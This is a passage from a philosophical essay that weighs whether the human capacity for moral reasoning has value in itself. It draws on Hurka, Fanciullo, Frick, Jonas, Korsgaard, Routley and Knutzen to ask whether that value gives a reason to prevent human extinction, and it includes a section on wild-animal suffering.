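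The total can also exceed the benefit simply because several people care about it. If three people each want the neighbour to get his dialysis, and each person's concern is worth 4, together they are worth 12. This is consistent with the comparative principle, which compares one attitude with its object, but it undermines the reason for having the principle. If three people feel compassion for a pain of −10, the total is now +2, and the pain has apparently made the world better. If a child falls down a well and a million people watch the rescue on television with real anguish, then on the same figures the accident is a good thing by a margin of nearly four million.

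Hardly anyone will believe that. G. E. Moore did hold, in the chapter "The Ideal" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that some wholes containing something evil are still great goods, such as courage and compassion. But his view is easier to accept about a brave rescuer than about an accident that many people witness.

Hurka could point out that the viewers' anguish is itself bad. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, reports Hurka's observation that we sometimes hide our injuries from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. If each viewer's distress is worth −3, each viewer adds only 1 overall. Eleven viewers would still outweigh the child's pain, so this reply raises the number of viewers needed without solving the problem.

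Another possibility is that each additional person's concern adds less than the one before, for instance 4, then 2, then 1, so that the sum never reaches 8. The value of Nadia's concern would then depend on how many strangers share it, which seems odd when she feels and does the same things either way.

Taking an average would avoid both problems. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports Hurka's argument that averaging is more plausible for human excellence than for welfare. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. A million viewers whose concern is worth 4 each would have an average of 4, just as one viewer would. But if another viewer cares only half as much as the rest, the average falls, and it would have been better in this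 respect if she hadn't cared or hadn't existed. Averaging also makes the value of moral agents much weaker support for the claim that extinction is bad. A million years of virtuous people would be no better in this respect than a century of them, and a future in which people became slightly less virtuous would be worse than none.

All of these solutions have problems, but simple addition seems the least plausible. Hurka's theory is therefore more convincing about why one person's concern is good than about how much concern a world should contain.

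### What moral reasoning adds to kindness

Hurka's theory gives value to more than moral reasoning. He says that wanting another person's pain to stop is virtuous even in someone who isn't thinking about good and evil. If the rhesus monkeys who stopped pulling a chain that shocked another monkey cared about that monkey, their concern was good in itself too. Some things with the same kind of value would then survive human extinction.

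Human reasoning adds the ability to adjust concern deliberately. Hurka holds that ideally we would care about things in proportion to how good or bad they are. If one person's pain is five times as bad as another's, it should trouble us five times as much. He imagines someone who cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's. She will choose seven units of good for herself over ten for a stranger only if she miscalculates, but she will choose nine for herself every time. Reasoning impartially could let her notice this bias and correct it. Hurka also considers it a virtue to want to find out about goods and evils we haven't noticed. No other animal is known to adjust its concern in these ways, so on Hurka's theory, if humanity were lost, some concern would remain in the world, but none that is known to be deliberately adjusted to the needs of strangers.

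Some philosophers think Hurka rates virtue too low. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian view that virtue is in some sense a greater good than the goods in the world it responds to. Others may suspect that virtue is just part of what makes a life go well for the virtuous person. In that case, losing it wouldn't be a separate loss, because future people's welfare already includes it. Mogensen explains that Hurka treats excellence as separate from well-being. When Achilles chooses a short, glorious life over a long and contented one, he seems to give up his own welfare for something else.

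### If only experiences are good

Hedonists reject all of this, because they think pleasure is the only thing with final value. Sidgwick argued first that nothing outside conscious life is good in itself, and then that pleasure is the only thing that makes conscious life good.

If he is right about the first step, Nadia's capacity has no final value while she is asleep, but her moral thinking while she is awake could still have some. His contemporary Hastings Rashdall, whom Shaver quotes at length, made this reply. Rashdall said that virtue consists of desires, choices and emotions, which are parts of consciousness just as much as pleasure is. When people call virtue good, they are praising what goes on in a good person's mind, not a mere power to produce pleasure, such as a bottle of port has.

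Sidgwick's case for the second step begins with the fact that virtue involves more than an experience. Two people can feel the same determination to act, although one has chosen rightly and the other wrongly. Sidgwick thought this difference couldn't matter in itself, any more than an unseen rock could, because it doesn't affect how their minds feel. Shaver replies that a choice and its rightness might together form a whole that is better than the choice alone, whereas an unseen rock doesn't form a valuable whole with anything.

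Sidgwick also appealed to what people do when virtue and happiness conflict. We admire self-discipline, but we think it has gone too far when a moral fanatic makes everyone wretched. He said he wouldn't try to make people more moral if he foresaw that this would make them less happy. Shaver points out that this shows at most that virtue is the lesser good. Quiet evenings can be good even if a parent always gives them up when her child is ill. It also isn't clear that everyone shares Sidgwick's preference. Shaver describes a woman so sympathetic that she sometimes helps when she isn't qualified to and makes matters worse. Some people would rather live in a world with her in it, even if it contained slightly less happiness.

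According to hedonists, if a torturer enjoys his victim's screams, his enjoyment makes the situation better than it would be if he felt nothing. Hurka thinks the enjoyment makes it worse, and that a compassionate onlooker's feelings are good. Hedonists can say that sadistic pleasure is bad because it leads to more torture, but that doesn't explain why it still seems bad in a torturer who will die before he can torture anyone else.

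These replies make it reasonable to believe that some uses of moral reasoning have final value, but they give little reason to think the capacity itself has final value when nobody is using it.

### The capacity for wickedness

Someone who can recognise what he owes to other people can also decide to ignore it. A wolf that kills a lamb isn't wicked, because it can't recognise any such duty. Ross lists some motives that seem to require moral understanding, such as the wish to make another person's character worse. He thinks this wish is rare, because people who corrupt others usually want money or pleasure. Wanting everybody to be as bad as possible would, he says, be "the motive not of a man but of a devil". If humans died out, the universe would lose the only beings known to be capable of moral goodness or wickedness.

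It doesn't help to say that reasoning is admirable however people use it. Hurka asks whether someone carrying out a complicated plan to hurt many people isn't being just as rational as if he were helping them. The same seems true of much moral reasoning. The landlord who cheats his tenants may have judged their claims with perfect fairness before deciding not to honour them.

A defender can reply that the capacity is good only when people use it well, as Kant thought that happiness is good only in people who deserve it. Or they can say that the capacity is always good and its misuse is a separate evil. Hurka treats malicious pleasure in this second way, as good because it is pleasure but evil because it is malicious, with the evil usually greater. By analogy, the landlord's capacity might be worth 2 and his misuse of it −4.

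Hurka argues that the first approach leads to a vicious circle when applied to pleasure. To exclude pleasure in evil things from the list of goods, we first need to know which things are evil, and some of those are pained reactions to good pleasures. Hiller shows that we can avoid the circle by starting with pleasures that aren't about anyone else's pleasure or pain, such as the taste of chocolate, and then moving on to pleasures that are. So both approaches are coherent, and the choice between them depends on which gives more believable results.

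The perfectionist tradition, which values the development of human abilities, suggests a different answer. Mogensen notes that such excellence may have no negative counterpart, since nobody can develop an ability to a degree below zero. If moral reasoning is good in the way that mathematical skill is good, a wicked person has less excellence than a good one, but never a negative amount. That would protect the capacity from the objection, but only by treating cruelty as a low level of excellence.

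We can add a third world to Ross's two, with the same amount of pleasure, inhabited by the contented creatures who never wonder what they owe to anyone. Most people would probably rank it below the virtuous world and above the vicious one. This ranking implies that if people misuse the capacity badly enough, the world would be better without it, as far as final value goes. The capacity could still have value in itself, because the evil of misusing it could outweigh that value, as in the landlord's case.

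To test whether the capacity is good in itself, we have to imagine people who never need to use it. Suppose that on one island nobody's interests ever conflict and nobody ever needs help. The islanders could reason about justice but never do. The creatures on a second island are just as happy but can't reason about justice. It is hard to be confident that the first island is better. Anyone who prefers it may be thinking of how the islanders would behave in an emergency, which is a practical benefit of the capacity.

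The case for final value is therefore strongest for using the capacity well, and having the capacity matters mainly because nobody can use it well otherwise. Some defenders will add that a good choice is worth more when the person could have chosen badly. That may be true, but it justifies only the possibility of acting wickedly, not wicked acts themselves. Nadia's decision to help her neighbour would be just as good if everyone else had been kind too.

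### How much weight the extra value has

Even if moral reasoning, used well, has some final value, Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that we should be wary of relying on that value or anything like it. His argument applies to every additional value view, including Frick's claim that humanity's special features give it final value. He prefers the view that the value of humanity's future is just the total welfare of the lives in it, though he admits that additional value views are more appealing at first sight.

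Fanciullo begins with a future in which people go on being born but all their lives are miserable, with no chance of improvement. The alternative is that humanity dies out peacefully because nobody has more children. He thinks dying out is clearly better, and that defenders of additional value should agree. The additional value must therefore have a limit. He looks for that limit by comparing extinction with a series of futures, each of which replaces one more life barely worth living with a life barely *not* worth living.

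To see the problem, suppose that there will be 1,000 more lives, half worth +1 and half worth −1. Total welfare is zero, so on Fanciullo's preferred view survival is exactly as good as extinction. Now suppose that humanity's survival has an extra value of 100. Survival is then better by 100, and turning a good life into a bad one lowers total welfare, and therefore that difference, by 2. After 50 such changes, there are 450 good lives and 550 bad ones, and total welfare is −100. Survival and extinction are then equally good, and one more change makes extinction better.

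Fanciullo asks why the limit should fall there. An extra value of 40 would put the limit at 20 changes, and an extra value of 600 would put it at 300. If the extra value were more than 1,000, survival would be better even if every life were bad. He thinks any choice among these figures is arbitrary.

A defender might say instead that the extra value counts only while total welfare isn't negative. This sets a clear limit, because a single change that makes total welfare negative is then enough to make extinction better. But Fanciullo objects that this makes the extra value trivial, since humanity's supposedly great value then depends on whether one person's life is barely worth living or barely not.

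The extra value of having moral agents is trivial only when the alternative is extinction and total welfare is almost exactly zero. Suppose we have to choose between a human future with welfare of 50 and a future of contented creatures with welfare of 120. If moral agents add 100 to the human future, its total value is 150, which makes it the better choice. The extra value also affects how much effort we should make to survive. If a good human future is worth 150 instead of 50, reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth three times as much. Oddly, though, this version of the view implies that a tiny change in one life can destroy the whole 100 at once, and its defenders would have to explain why.

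They might prefer to say that the values don't allow exact comparison. Fanciullo borrows an example from Parfit, who thought that Einstein and Bach may be imprecisely equal in genius. If so, neither was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper from Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Similarly, the extra value might be something between 60 and 140. Survival would then be better for the first 30 changes, neither better nor worse than extinction for the next 40, and worse after that. But Fanciullo points out that survival still becomes worse at some point, and that there is no principled way to say where.

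### Whether every theory has this problem

A natural reply is that anyone who believes in more than one value has this difficulty. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to Edward would do 100 units of good, while breaking it would do 101 units of good for James. He thinks we should keep the promise, but break it if the difference were large enough. He doesn't say how large, yet hardly anyone concludes that promises don't matter. Rawls complained that a theory without rules for weighing its principles is "half a conception", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. Ross thought being faithful to the moral facts mattered more than having a tidy system.

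A theory can avoid assigning weights to its values by always putting one value first, but the results are often hard to accept. Ross's ranking of virtue above any amount of pleasure would settle Fanciullo's cases without awkward numerical weights, but it would also imply that humanity should continue in endless agony for the sake of a little virtue.

Adding up welfare also takes more weighing than the figures +1 and −1 show. Before calling a life barely worth living, we have to decide how many pleasant days make up for a day of severe pain. Hurka describes hedonists who give equal weight to pain and pleasure of the same intensity, and others who give pain more weight. If bad lives count double, the 1,000 lives have a total of −500 before anyone changes one. Fanciullo could answer that people can often tell from experience which trade-offs they would accept within their own lives, but nobody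 has comparable experience of trading lives against the value of humanity.

That difference is real, because most of us have broken a promise for a good reason and kept one when it was inconvenient, and comparing such cases gives us a rough sense of how much promises weigh. We have no similar stock of cases about extinction. So the reply shows that an additional value needn't be unreal just because nobody can state its weight, but it doesn't show what the weight is. Fanciullo concedes that the facts might be hidden from us and that additional value views could be true, but he thinks we should still be especially suspicious of them, because adding up welfare gives a straightforward answer in every case.

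Hurka's comparative principle can narrow the range, at least for the value of moral concern. Suppose that one person responds appropriately to each of the 1,000 lives, by being glad of a good life or sorry about a bad one. If each response is worth 40% of its object, the responses add 400 in total, and the limit falls at 200 changes. The 40% is still a guess, but under the principle it must be below 100%. The responses must therefore add less than 1,000, so extinction has to be better than a future in which all the lives are bad. Fanciullo wanted this verdict about miserable futures, and here it follows from a principle that Hurka defends for other reasons. It follows only if concern for each life comes from one person, or if the concern of several people doesn't simply add up. If three people's compassion for the same bad life could together be worth more than the life is bad, then a miserable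 world full of sympathetic people would be better than an empty one.

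## Whether its value is a reason to keep it in existence

Even if moral reasoning, used well, is good in itself, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to keep it in existence. A father may think his daughter's early childhood is one of the best things in the world without wanting to prolong it. Fireworks, jokes and farewell dinners are good too, and people don't try to keep them going. A reason to preserve moral reasoning therefore needs a further argument, and philosophers have offered several. How strong that reason would be is a separate question, and Fanciullo's difficulty with it still stands.

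### Conserving what we value

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that if humanity has final value, the right response is to try to sustain it. He traces this value to features such as language, science and sensitivity to moral reasons, but he assumes that humanity has it without arguing for it, so his paper can't settle whether it does.

For that step, Frick draws on Samuel Scheffler and G. A. Cohen. Scheffler pointed out in 2007 that it is hard to make sense of people who value something but see no reason of any kind to sustain it. Suppose a woman says she treasures the village choir, which will fold unless someone unlocks the hall on Thursdays. If she lives next door and has a key but sees no reason to unlock it, we would doubt that she treasures the choir. Cohen argued in "A Truth in Conservatism" (2004) for a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. On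 this view, a college that could replace a fine old building with a slightly finer new one has some reason to keep the old one. Cohen, a socialist, didn't think this bias excused keeping unjust institutions.

James Lenman had already raised a difficulty for this kind of argument in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002). It may be good that white rhinoceroses and jazz exist. But every species and every style of music will end some day, and Lenman doubts that it is better, from an impersonal and timeless standpoint, for them to last longer. If a greater number of rhinos would not make the universe better, it is unclear why having rhinos for longer would. The same would be true of humans.

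Frick replies that Lenman has the wrong response to value in mind. If our task were to produce as much value as possible, we would have to ask how much jazz the universe ought to contain, and there is no sensible answer. But we can also respond to a valuable thing by looking after it. When Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, died in 2018, two females were left. Their keepers could see a reason to protect them without having a view about the ideal number of rhino-years.

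Lenman and Frick disagree less than they seem to. Lenman accepts that people can have good reasons, as members of a particular generation, to care about extinction. He denies only that these reasons still hold when we look at history from outside. Someone who values moral reasoning can accept this, since anyone deciding whether to guard against extinction lives at a particular time. But she can then say only that people who have the capacity should keep it going, not that a universe with a long period of moral reasoning is better than one with a short period.

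The father's case shows that Scheffler's observation has exceptions, but these seem to be things with an ending built into them. A joke needs a punchline, and a childhood is good partly because it leads to being grown up. Moral reasoning has no such ending, which makes it more like the choir. Nadia can finish deciding whether to drive her neighbour to dialysis, but that doesn't complete moral reasoning the way a punchline completes a joke.

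It is less clear what we would be conserving. Cohen's bias favours particular things, such as this building, over others just as good. The capacity for impartial moral reasoning is a general ability that many different beings could have. If we value the human tradition of moral argument, including Woolman's visits to slaveholders, Cohen's view applies directly, but it gives us a reason to keep that tradition in particular. If we value the ability itself, whoever has it, Scheffler's observation still applies, but a bias towards what already exists adds little reason to preserve it.

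Scheffler was also describing people who already value something, so his observation gives no reason to someone who has never cared about moral reasoning for its own sake. To give her one, we would first have to show that she *ought* to value it, and Frick's assumption doesn't show that.

### Jonas on responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted an argument that would bind people whether or not they cared about humanity's survival. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that because technology had put that survival in our hands, ethics needed a new rule, that we must not compromise "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, Tiarsmith (2013) examines three attempts Jonas made to justify such a rule. The earliest is about economic life rather than moral reasoning.

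Jonas's argument starts from living things in general. A plant or a worm works to stay alive, and Jonas thinks that in doing so it affirms that its existence is worth having. He concludes that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, even though particular purposes may be bad. He says that even someone who denies this and seeks release from all purposes, as in the doctrine of nirvana, has made that release their purpose. Humans have the capacity in its highest form because they can choose their purposes, so he puts them first among the things we must preserve.

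The point about nirvana proves little. A doctor who campaigns against malaria has a purpose, but she isn't committed to thinking it good that such campaigners should always exist, and she hopes they won't. Tiarsmith objects that the ability to choose purposes makes evil acts possible as well as good ones. The ability might therefore be valuable only because nobody can act rightly without it. A similar conclusion about the capacity for moral reasoning seemed to follow from the examples of the sleeping torturer and the cheating landlord.

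In a later essay Jonas relied on the capacity for responsibility, which is much more like the capacity at issue here. Combined with what he had said in the book, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans are the only known beings capable of taking responsibility.
2. We recognise intuitively that this capacity has a value greater than anything that came before it.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
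4. When something that ought to exist comes into our power, we ought to preserve it.
5. Technology has brought humanity's survival into our power.

The conclusion is that we ought to preserve humanity. One attraction of the argument is that it doesn't give rights to people who don't exist yet. The duty comes from the value of there being responsible beings at all, not from anything we owe to particular future people.

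Jonas treats the third step as true by definition, because for him, to call a thing good in itself is to say that it ought to exist. The second step then already contains nearly everything he set out to prove, although the argument isn't circular in the strict sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Anyone who doubts that responsible beings must continue will doubt, for the same reason, that responsibility is good in Jonas's sense. If "good in itself" means only what most philosophers mean by it, the third step isn't true by definition and needs a defence. Scheffler's observation about valuing would be one, but Jonas's argument then becomes Frick's.

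Jonas admitted that the second step rests on intuition rather than proof. Tiarsmith thinks this defeats the argument, because an intuition can't answer someone who doesn't share it. The philosopher Jan Narveson regards the continued existence of humans as a matter of preference, and Tiarsmith thinks this preference and Jonas's intuition have equal justifying force. This seems too strict, because claims about final value nearly always rest on intuition at some point, including the claim that agony is bad. One can fairly object that Jonas's intuition is less widely shared than the one about agony, and that it concerns a capacity people often abuse.

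Jonas also put the point more directly, writing that if a human being can have responsibility, he must have it, since here "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition for the actuality" (quoted in Chernilo 2017, *Responsibility*). His model was a parent with a newborn baby. The baby is helpless and the parent can help, and that is enough to create the duty. Jonas accepted that nobody could have been obliged to create humans, but he thought that once humans existed, even by blind chance, they were committed to continuing.

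But the duty in the baby's case depends on there being a baby. A lifeguard who can save a drowning swimmer must do so, but it doesn't follow that the world must always contain lifeguards. If the sea dried up, it wouldn't be wrong to let the profession die out. So our ability to take responsibility may show that we have duties while we exist, but it doesn't show that we must ensure someone always exists to have them.

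Tiarsmith rejects Jonas's arguments but tries to save his conclusion. Tiarsmith argues that if a moral principle is binding, we can't consistently be neutral about whether anyone will be around to follow it, so every binding principle brings a duty to preserve the conditions that make it possible. Smallpox is a counterexample. Until the disease was eradicated, doctors had a duty to care for people who had it, but they had no duty to keep it going so that there would be patients to care for.

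Tiarsmith could answer that this was one duty among many, whereas extinction would end all of them at once. But the difference matters less than it seems. In Fanciullo's future, where every life is miserable, compassion might require us to have no more children. Compassionate people would then die out because they had followed their own principle, and they would have made no logical mistake. Being committed to a principle means following it when it applies, and someone can do that while thinking that one day it may apply to nobody.

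### If valuers are the source of value

Another way to connect value with survival is to say that nothing would have any value without beings like us. Kant's remark that a creation without humans would be a waste comes from his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he asks what the world might be for. He thinks the answer has to be beings with a good will, because when someone acts morally, it no longer makes sense to ask what further purpose her existence serves. He doesn't think it is enough that humans can look at the world and understand it. Nor is their happiness enough, since we can still ask why there should be happy beings.

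This conclusion suits a defender of moral reasoning, because it gives the special place to moral agents and not to intelligent or contented ones. But a thing can be in vain only if it was supposed to achieve something. An empty concert hall is a waste in a way that an empty valley isn't, because people built the hall for concerts. Kant thought we have to judge nature *as if* it had a purpose, and connected this with a moral belief in God. Someone who doesn't judge nature this way can agree that the world would have no final purpose without humans, and add that it has none now either.

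In "Kant's Formula of Humanity" (1986), Korsgaard gives an argument that doesn't depend on nature's purposes. She reasons backwards from ordinary choices to what makes them worthwhile. Collecting stamps, for example, is worth a man's time only because he cares about it. If he believes it is worthwhile, he must think that his own considered choice can make it so. Korsgaard argues that he can think this only if he believes that he has value as a being who chooses for reasons, and that this value doesn't depend on anyone's choice. As in *The Sources of Normativity*, consistency then requires him to see the same value in everyone else who can choose for reasons.

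The last steps are doubtful. Rae Langton and other philosophers have objected that a being could confer value without having it, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married herself. The stamp collector may only need to think that his choices can make things worthwhile, not that he himself is valuable.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is mainly about how to treat people who exist. Kant distinguishes an end we try to bring about, such as a finished bridge, from an end that already exists and that we must not act against. Humanity is the second kind of end. We respect it by not lying to people or using them merely as tools, and we can do this without ensuring that more people will exist. A childless man who treats everyone he meets with respect hasn't failed to value humanity in Korsgaard's sense.

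There is also a difficulty with the argument that valuers are indispensable because all value comes from them. If all value does come from valuers, the world after the last one has gone would contain nothing good or bad. Its value might be zero, which would make it worse than a good human future. But it might instead have no value at all, not even zero. In that case we couldn't rank it below a world with people in it, so we couldn't say that losing all valuers makes things worse.

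In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley described a case that tests whether value disappears when no one is left to value things. The last man to survive the collapse of the world's societies sets about destroying every living thing he can, animal and plant, before he dies. We can stipulate that he does so painlessly. No human will ever miss them. Routley thought that the man acts wrongly, and many people agree. If only plants are left, and he spends his last week burning down a redwood forest, the case no longer relies on animals' interest in staying alive.

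If burning the forest is wrong because of what the forest is worth, then the forest keeps its value when nobody is left to value it. One objection is that we are reacting to the man's character, since wanting to destroy something splendid for no reason is an ugly trait. But we would probably think the trait ugly only because we think the forest is worth sparing, since a man who spent his last week smashing pebbles would seem little worse than odd.

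Six years later, Routley and Routley explained in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* how value could depend on valuers who need never exist. On their account, what is valuable depends on how ideal valuers would rank different situations, so an unvisited forest can be better than a field of ash whatever actual people prefer. They also point out that valuers can care about things that aren't in their own interests. An environmentalist can work to protect a wilderness she never expects to see, and insisting that she must be doing it for some benefit to herself only confuses matters.

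They have their own argument about where explanations of value stop. Suppose that forests are valuable only as a means to human interests. Then something has to make human interests worth serving. If that is always some further goal, the explanation never ends. If it stops at a goal that is valuable for its own sake, then not everything valuable is a mere means. A person who accepts one such value can't dismiss others as incoherent. The same holds for someone who says that humans are uniquely valuable *because* they can reason morally, since that already treats moral reasoning as worth something apart from its use to humans. Korsgaard also thinks that explanations stop at something with unconditional value, so this argument doesn't refute her, but it does mean that she needs a reason for stopping only at rational beings.

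The last man example doesn't show that moral agents ought to continue, because he is the last one whether he burns the forest or spares it. It does challenge the claim that they must continue because everything else would be worthless without them. If the forest would still have value without them, then extinction would remove the value of moral reasoning but leave other values intact. That is a smaller loss than Kant had in mind, but it is all the three-premise argument requires. Whether this loss gives us a reason to prevent it is the same question that the example of the woman and her choir raises.

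### Unfinished moral work

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had little sympathy for the idea that we should create people for the sake of their happiness. He still hoped in 1978 that humanity would continue, because its past seemed to him an "exciting story that involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Bennett regarded this hope as a personal preference, but Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that others could share.

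Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value a human activity can have. Art is worth continuing, but it has no goal that would complete it. Picasso supposedly said after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has the goal of understanding nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Knutzen calls the value of getting closer progress-value. It gives us a reason to hope that humanity won't stop now, just as a relay team has a reason to want its next runner to take the baton. If the race lasted several lifetimes, the early runners would share in the victory even though they died before the finish. In the same way, Woolman shares in the achievement of the Quakers' ban on slaveholding, although he didn't live to see it.

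Knutzen counts the achievement of a just world among humanity's unfinished projects, but denies that such moral goals give us any reason to keep humanity in existence, and criticises Ord for suggesting otherwise. We ought to make sure that people have enough to eat *if* there are going to be people, but that isn't a reason for there to be people, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. Past injustices likewise give us reasons to make amends, but Knutzen thinks they don't give us reasons to keep the species going.

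Knutzen is right about many moral goals. Nobody would count the absence of hunger on Mars as a success for famine relief, for example. But Knutzen defines moral goods narrowly, as those that keep shared life up to basic standards of decency and justice. The wholly just community in Parfit's list of ideal goods seems to require more. Its members would see what they owed to each other and gladly give it. The absence of injustice on Mars doesn't amount to such a community.

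One kind of moral work, the continuing effort to find out what is right, also fits Knutzen's account of science. Knutzen counts knowledge as a nonmoral good, and moral knowledge is a kind of knowledge. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that religious belief had long prevented the free development of moral reasoning and that very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work, so the subject was at a very early stage. He thought we couldn't yet tell whether everyone would one day agree about ethics, as mathematicians do about mathematics. If he was right, extinction now would interrupt an inquiry that had barely begun. This is a better reason than the one Knutzen rejects, because extinction would leave moral questions unanswered.

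Whether such an inquiry has a goal depends partly on whether Street or the realists are right. If there are independent moral truths, the goal is to discover them, though Street's argument gives us reason to doubt that we could tell we were getting closer. If there aren't, people could still be working towards the views they would hold after thorough reflection. Different people might then reach different views, and it would be less natural to speak of one human project that extinction would leave unfinished.

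Knutzen considers the objection that progress which makes nobody better off is pointless. If people holding lights could form a chain whose beautiful pattern was visible only from space, where there is no one to see it, and they got nothing out of it, they would have no reason to form the chain. Knutzen replies that science is different because understanding nature is worth having and people find meaning in contributing to that understanding. The reply works at least as well for moral inquiry. Few people would say that the Quakers' discovery about slavery was worth making only for the happiness it produced, even if the happiness was by far the most important thing about it.

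Lenman argued that human history has no natural story shape, so we can't say that an early end would cut it off in the middle. This objection doesn't apply to Knutzen's view, which requires only that projects have goals, not that history as a whole does. But it follows that this reason to avoid extinction lasts no longer than the projects do. Knutzen accepts that if humanity completed all its valuable goals, extinction would no longer be bad in this respect.

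That makes unfinished moral work an odd reason for keeping the capacity in existence. People who had completed their moral progress would still have the capacity. On Frick's view they would have as much reason to preserve it as we do, but Knutzen's argument would give them none. Her argument gives us a reason to want moral reasoners to continue for as long as they are making progress, which may be a very long time, but wanting this isn't the same as valuing their capacity.

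### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that the loss of rational life would help make extinction wrong. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), she applies Scanlon's contractualism, which requires any objection to an act to be made on some person's behalf. People who never exist have no complaint about not existing, and she asks who would be there to lament the end of rational life.

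Finneron-Burns thinks that causing extinction could wrong people, but only those alive at the time. Each of them would have an overwhelming complaint against being killed, or against being left to live out their life in despair. But if everyone freely and cheerfully decided to have no children, and the last generation died peacefully in old age, on her view nobody would have been wronged.

In answer to her question about lamenting, we can lament the loss now, by our own standards. When the last moral agent dies, the ability to recognise that anything has been lost is part of what is lost, but a loss is no smaller because nobody is left to mourn it. If a tyrant wiped out a language by killing everyone who spoke it or had ever heard of it, nobody would be left to miss it, and that would not count in the tyrant's favour.

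This removes one reason for thinking the loss couldn't be bad, though it doesn't show that it would be. It also doesn't refute Finneron-Burns, because an event can be bad without wronging anyone. If lightning burns down an old library, that is bad even though no one has been wronged. Scanlon himself limits his theory to what people owe to each other, and accepts that other values, such as those of nature and excellence, can give us reasons even when no one has a complaint. The value of moral reasoning could be one of them.

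Tiarsmith finds a paradox in theories, such as Rawls's, that consider only what we owe to future people. If we leave our descendants a badly depleted world, we treat them unjustly. If we deplete it so thoroughly that there are no descendants, we treat nobody unjustly, so it seems we can escape our obligation by doing more damage. Contractualists can reply that many obligations work this way. For example, you can avoid breaking a promise by never making one. But few people would accept that as a complete account of what is wrong with making the planet uninhabitable. Even if doing so wronged nobody, it would still be bad in a way the account omits.

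The value of moral reasoning can also enter contractualism indirectly, through the people who care about it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one will come after us. He thinks many activities, including research whose results lie far in the future, would then seem much less worth doing. Someone who had spent forty years trying to make her country's courts fairer might feel that her work had lost much of its point. If other people had caused the infertility, she could complain about what they had done to her. Her complaint would be personal, as Scanlon's theory requires, but it would depend on her caring about justice among people she will never meet.

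The distinction between bad and wrong also limits what the value of moral reasoning could justify. If the only way to prevent a peaceful extinction were to force women to have children, they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, however valuable moral reasoning is. A reason to keep moral reasoners in existence doesn't give anyone in particular a duty to produce one. In a last generation that had freely chosen to have no children, a man might tell a friend that they were letting something precious come to an end. He might be right, but if she had thought about it and still didn't want a baby, she would wrong nobody by not having one.

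## What moral reasoners do for everyone else

A last generation of humans that freely chose to have no children might wrong nobody, but its choice could still leave other animals worse off. In parts of Europe, for example, officials have put out bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and nobody would do this if humans died out.

If moral reasoning has instrumental value, some of that value lies in what it does for creatures that can't reason morally. An Earth without moral agents would still have good things in it, such as otters enjoying a swim. But they would happen by accident, since nobody would bring about good things because they were good or stop bad things because they were bad.

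Natural selection can't do what moral reasoners do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that flight evolved without anyone aiming at it, because it helped animals reproduce. Pain helps them reproduce too. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal loses all its future offspring if an injury kills it, far more than it could gain from any single meal.

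Vaccinating foxes against rabies is only a weak example of what moral reasoning does. Officials do it mainly to protect people and pets, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz classify the benefit to wild animals as a side effect. A clever species with no morals would do the same if rabies threatened it. Treating a parasite that harmed only foxes would be a stronger example, because the only reason to act would be the foxes' own suffering.

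### Wild animals

There are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. Many of these animals live very briefly. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and if the number of cod stays constant, only about two of her young survive to replace her and her mate. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, most of them almost immediately.

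We don't know whether wild animals' lives are bad on the whole. A newly hatched cod may feel nothing. We also don't know how to compare a beetle's experiences with a person's, and the choice of method can reverse the answer. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million. If we weight animals by neuron count, one human counts for as much as 86,000 bees, but if we use the square root of that count, the figure is about 290. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people settle other planets and take animals with them. That future was good overall with the first set of weights and bad with the second. They had little confidence in the model's other assumptions, which could also change the result.

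Many wild animals suffer terribly. If humans disappeared, that suffering could continue for hundreds of millions of years, and no remaining species is known to be able to ask whether it should stop. People might one day vaccinate wild animals for the animals' own sake, or give them contraceptives so that fewer of their young starve.

So far, though, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which has reduced their numbers. This has prevented an enormous amount of suffering if most wild lives are bad, but it has been an enormous loss if most are good. Hardly anyone did it for the animals' sake, so we can learn little from it about what moral reasoning can do for them.

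People could also make things much worse. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but settlers might take insects and other animals to planets where nothing had ever suffered. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* puts the chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced at about 70%. That estimate leaves out happiness, so it doesn't imply that the future would be bad overall. The wild-animal argument depends on what future people care about, because spacecraft that could carry out a rescue could also spread wild-animal suffering.

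### Leaving the decision to later

Extinction would permanently end humanity's ability to change course. If we aren't sure whether humanity should spread into space, we could leave the question to descendants who know more and have thought about it for longer. If they decided against it, they could stay on Earth. Philosophers call the worth of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

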